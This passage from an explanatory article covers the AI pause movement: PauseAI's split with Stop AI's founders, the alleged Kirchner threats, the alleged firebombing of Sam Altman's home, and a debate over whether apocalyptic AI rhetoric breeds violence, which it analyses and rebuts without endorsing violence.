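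Campaigners who wait for a more dangerous model would protect their credibility but give up the chance of an early success. Suppose an early campaign has a 5 percent chance of winning a pause, a later one has a 30 percent chance, and an early pause would be as useful as a late one. Campaigning both times is then worthwhile only if a failed first attempt lowers the later chance by less than about 3.7 percentage points, so even a small loss of credibility from ridicule could make the early campaign a mistake. But a failed campaign can also leave behind members and experience that improve the odds next time, as Elmore's group presumably hopes.

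Repeated dire warnings can wear people out even if no forecast fails. One supporter of the movement wrote about becoming severely depressed and anxious many times, and thought that after enough of these warnings people either feel overwhelmed or stop listening. The supporter wanted campaigners to celebrate their victories at least as loudly as they "beat the drum of doom".

### Elmore's break with the founders of Stop AI

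Campaigners can also lose credibility because of what other people do. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter left PauseAI in the dispute over illegal protests, and Elmore told Fortune, "I kicked them out" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

A difference in p(doom) can't easily explain that break. Elmore has put the probability of the worst outcomes at 50 to 60 percent, and Stop AI's figure of 99 percent is less than twice as high. Reichstadter also evidently didn't need to believe in the end of the world to take up civil disobedience, since he had done so for other causes. In 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's decision on abortion.

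For some members of Stop AI, the belief probably does matter. Ellen wrote in 2024 that Kirchner and Reichstadter were so serious about stopping AI that they were willing to be arrested repeatedly. Wynd Kaufmyn, who went to jail after locking OpenAI's doors, told IBTimes UK she was "sounding the alarm". Still, locking a door to draw attention to a danger is very different from hurting anyone, and Stop AI has said from the start that it will not work with activists who have violent plans.

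In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another leader of Stop AI. According to Goldman, this happened during an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared within days. Members warned OpenAI and the police. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and "murder people", and the company told its staff to shelter in place. No attack took place, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

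Nobody has heard Kirchner's side of this, but Stop AI expelled a founder and reported him, at some risk to its own reputation. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the group tolerates violence.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate alight. Authorities arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that he travelled to California to kill Altman, and that less than an hour after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down.

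The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The state charges are two counts of attempted murder and other felonies (San Francisco District Attorney's Office, *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER*, 2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May (Newsday, 2026).

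Prosecutors say the man accused of attacking Sam Altman was carrying a document that listed the names and addresses of AI executives. The document had a section on "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint, as quoted by Slashdot from the Wall Street Journal. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, and attributed his actions to a mental health crisis, not a wish to harm anyone (Associated Press, 2026). Ward also accuses prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder case to gain a billionaire's support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

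In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and nobody appears to have shown that Moreno-Gama had help.

The last widely reported hearing took place on 8 July. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion, which in California can mean treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not asking for it then. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. At that point no court had decided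 whether the defendant did what prosecutors allege, or why.

Both campaign groups condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had used their public forums. PauseAI said he joined its Discord chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. One, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore said that PauseAI US organises its own members elsewhere, and that Moreno-Gama had never taken further steps to join or held any role.

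Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Somebody told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it may also have left nobody there able to notice if he became more unwell.

### Whether certainty of extinction leads to violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks the movement is partly responsible. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that if prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised when someone takes extreme action. Young and anxious followers looking for a purpose "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric", even if nobody calls for violence.

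Weiss-Blatt extended the criticism to Elmore, pointing to a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds a sign that reads "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence, but said she was "raising the stakes about doom". It is fair to criticize the sign, because it leaves out any 5 or 10 percent risk, and a stranger who saw it would assume Elmore thinks doom is nearly certain. Arguing from moderate risk in essays doesn't help a campaigner's reputation for moderation if her signs omit the probability.

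Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against lumping together people who want to destroy technology by force and people who ask for regulation or a pause. In his account, the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers who broke machines, objected to losing their livelihoods and became violent only after nobody listened. He thinks ignoring people's fears about AI could also lead to violence, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

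Weiss-Blatt and Lubrano could both be right. Suppose, for illustration, that believing that extinction is certain raises a person's chance of committing a violent act from one in ten million to one in a million. The belief would cause most of the violence among believers, as Weiss-Blatt fears, but 999,999 believers in every million would remain peaceful.

Two cases can't show whether believing that extinction is nearly certain pushes people towards violence. Kirchner is not known to have attacked OpenAI, and Moreno-Gama's estimate of the risk is not public, though the document he allegedly carried suggests it was high. If one in twenty people worried about AI held this belief, and it had nothing to do with violence, two unrelated attackers would both hold it only once in 400 times. Two proven cases would therefore suggest a link, but they wouldn't show whether the belief had pushed the men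 towards violence or whether people already in a crisis are drawn to frightening beliefs.

Fear of extinction is also not the only possible motive for such attacks. In the same month as the attack on Altman's home, an unknown person fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note that read "no data centers", according to the Journal article that Slashdot excerpts. The note suggests a grievance unrelated to superintelligence.

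The near-certainty case isn't unique in how it could be used to argue for violence either. A 10 percent risk of extinction means about 820 million expected deaths, and a 95 percent risk means about 7.8 billion. Someone could try to justify an attack with either number. Both arguments fail, because hurting one executive would not stop his company or its rivals, and would make a treaty harder to get. Most people also think it is wrong to try to kill someone because of a forecast.

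Believing that doom is nearly certain could still affect people in ways that arithmetic doesn't capture. A person who expects to die within a few years may see little point in obeying the law or protecting a career, and someone who is already ill may hear "everyone dies" as an instruction to act. If campaigners who believe extinction is likely are right, staying silent would be dangerous too, but they can give frightened people something useful and peaceful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising "all the more important" for that reason.

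Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, she had to answer questions about a man she had never worked with, and she said she felt "smeared". Her estimates and her opposition to law-breaking did little to protect her, because the public knew little about the movement and the two groups have similar names. She expects people to learn to tell the groups apart as AI becomes a bigger political issue.
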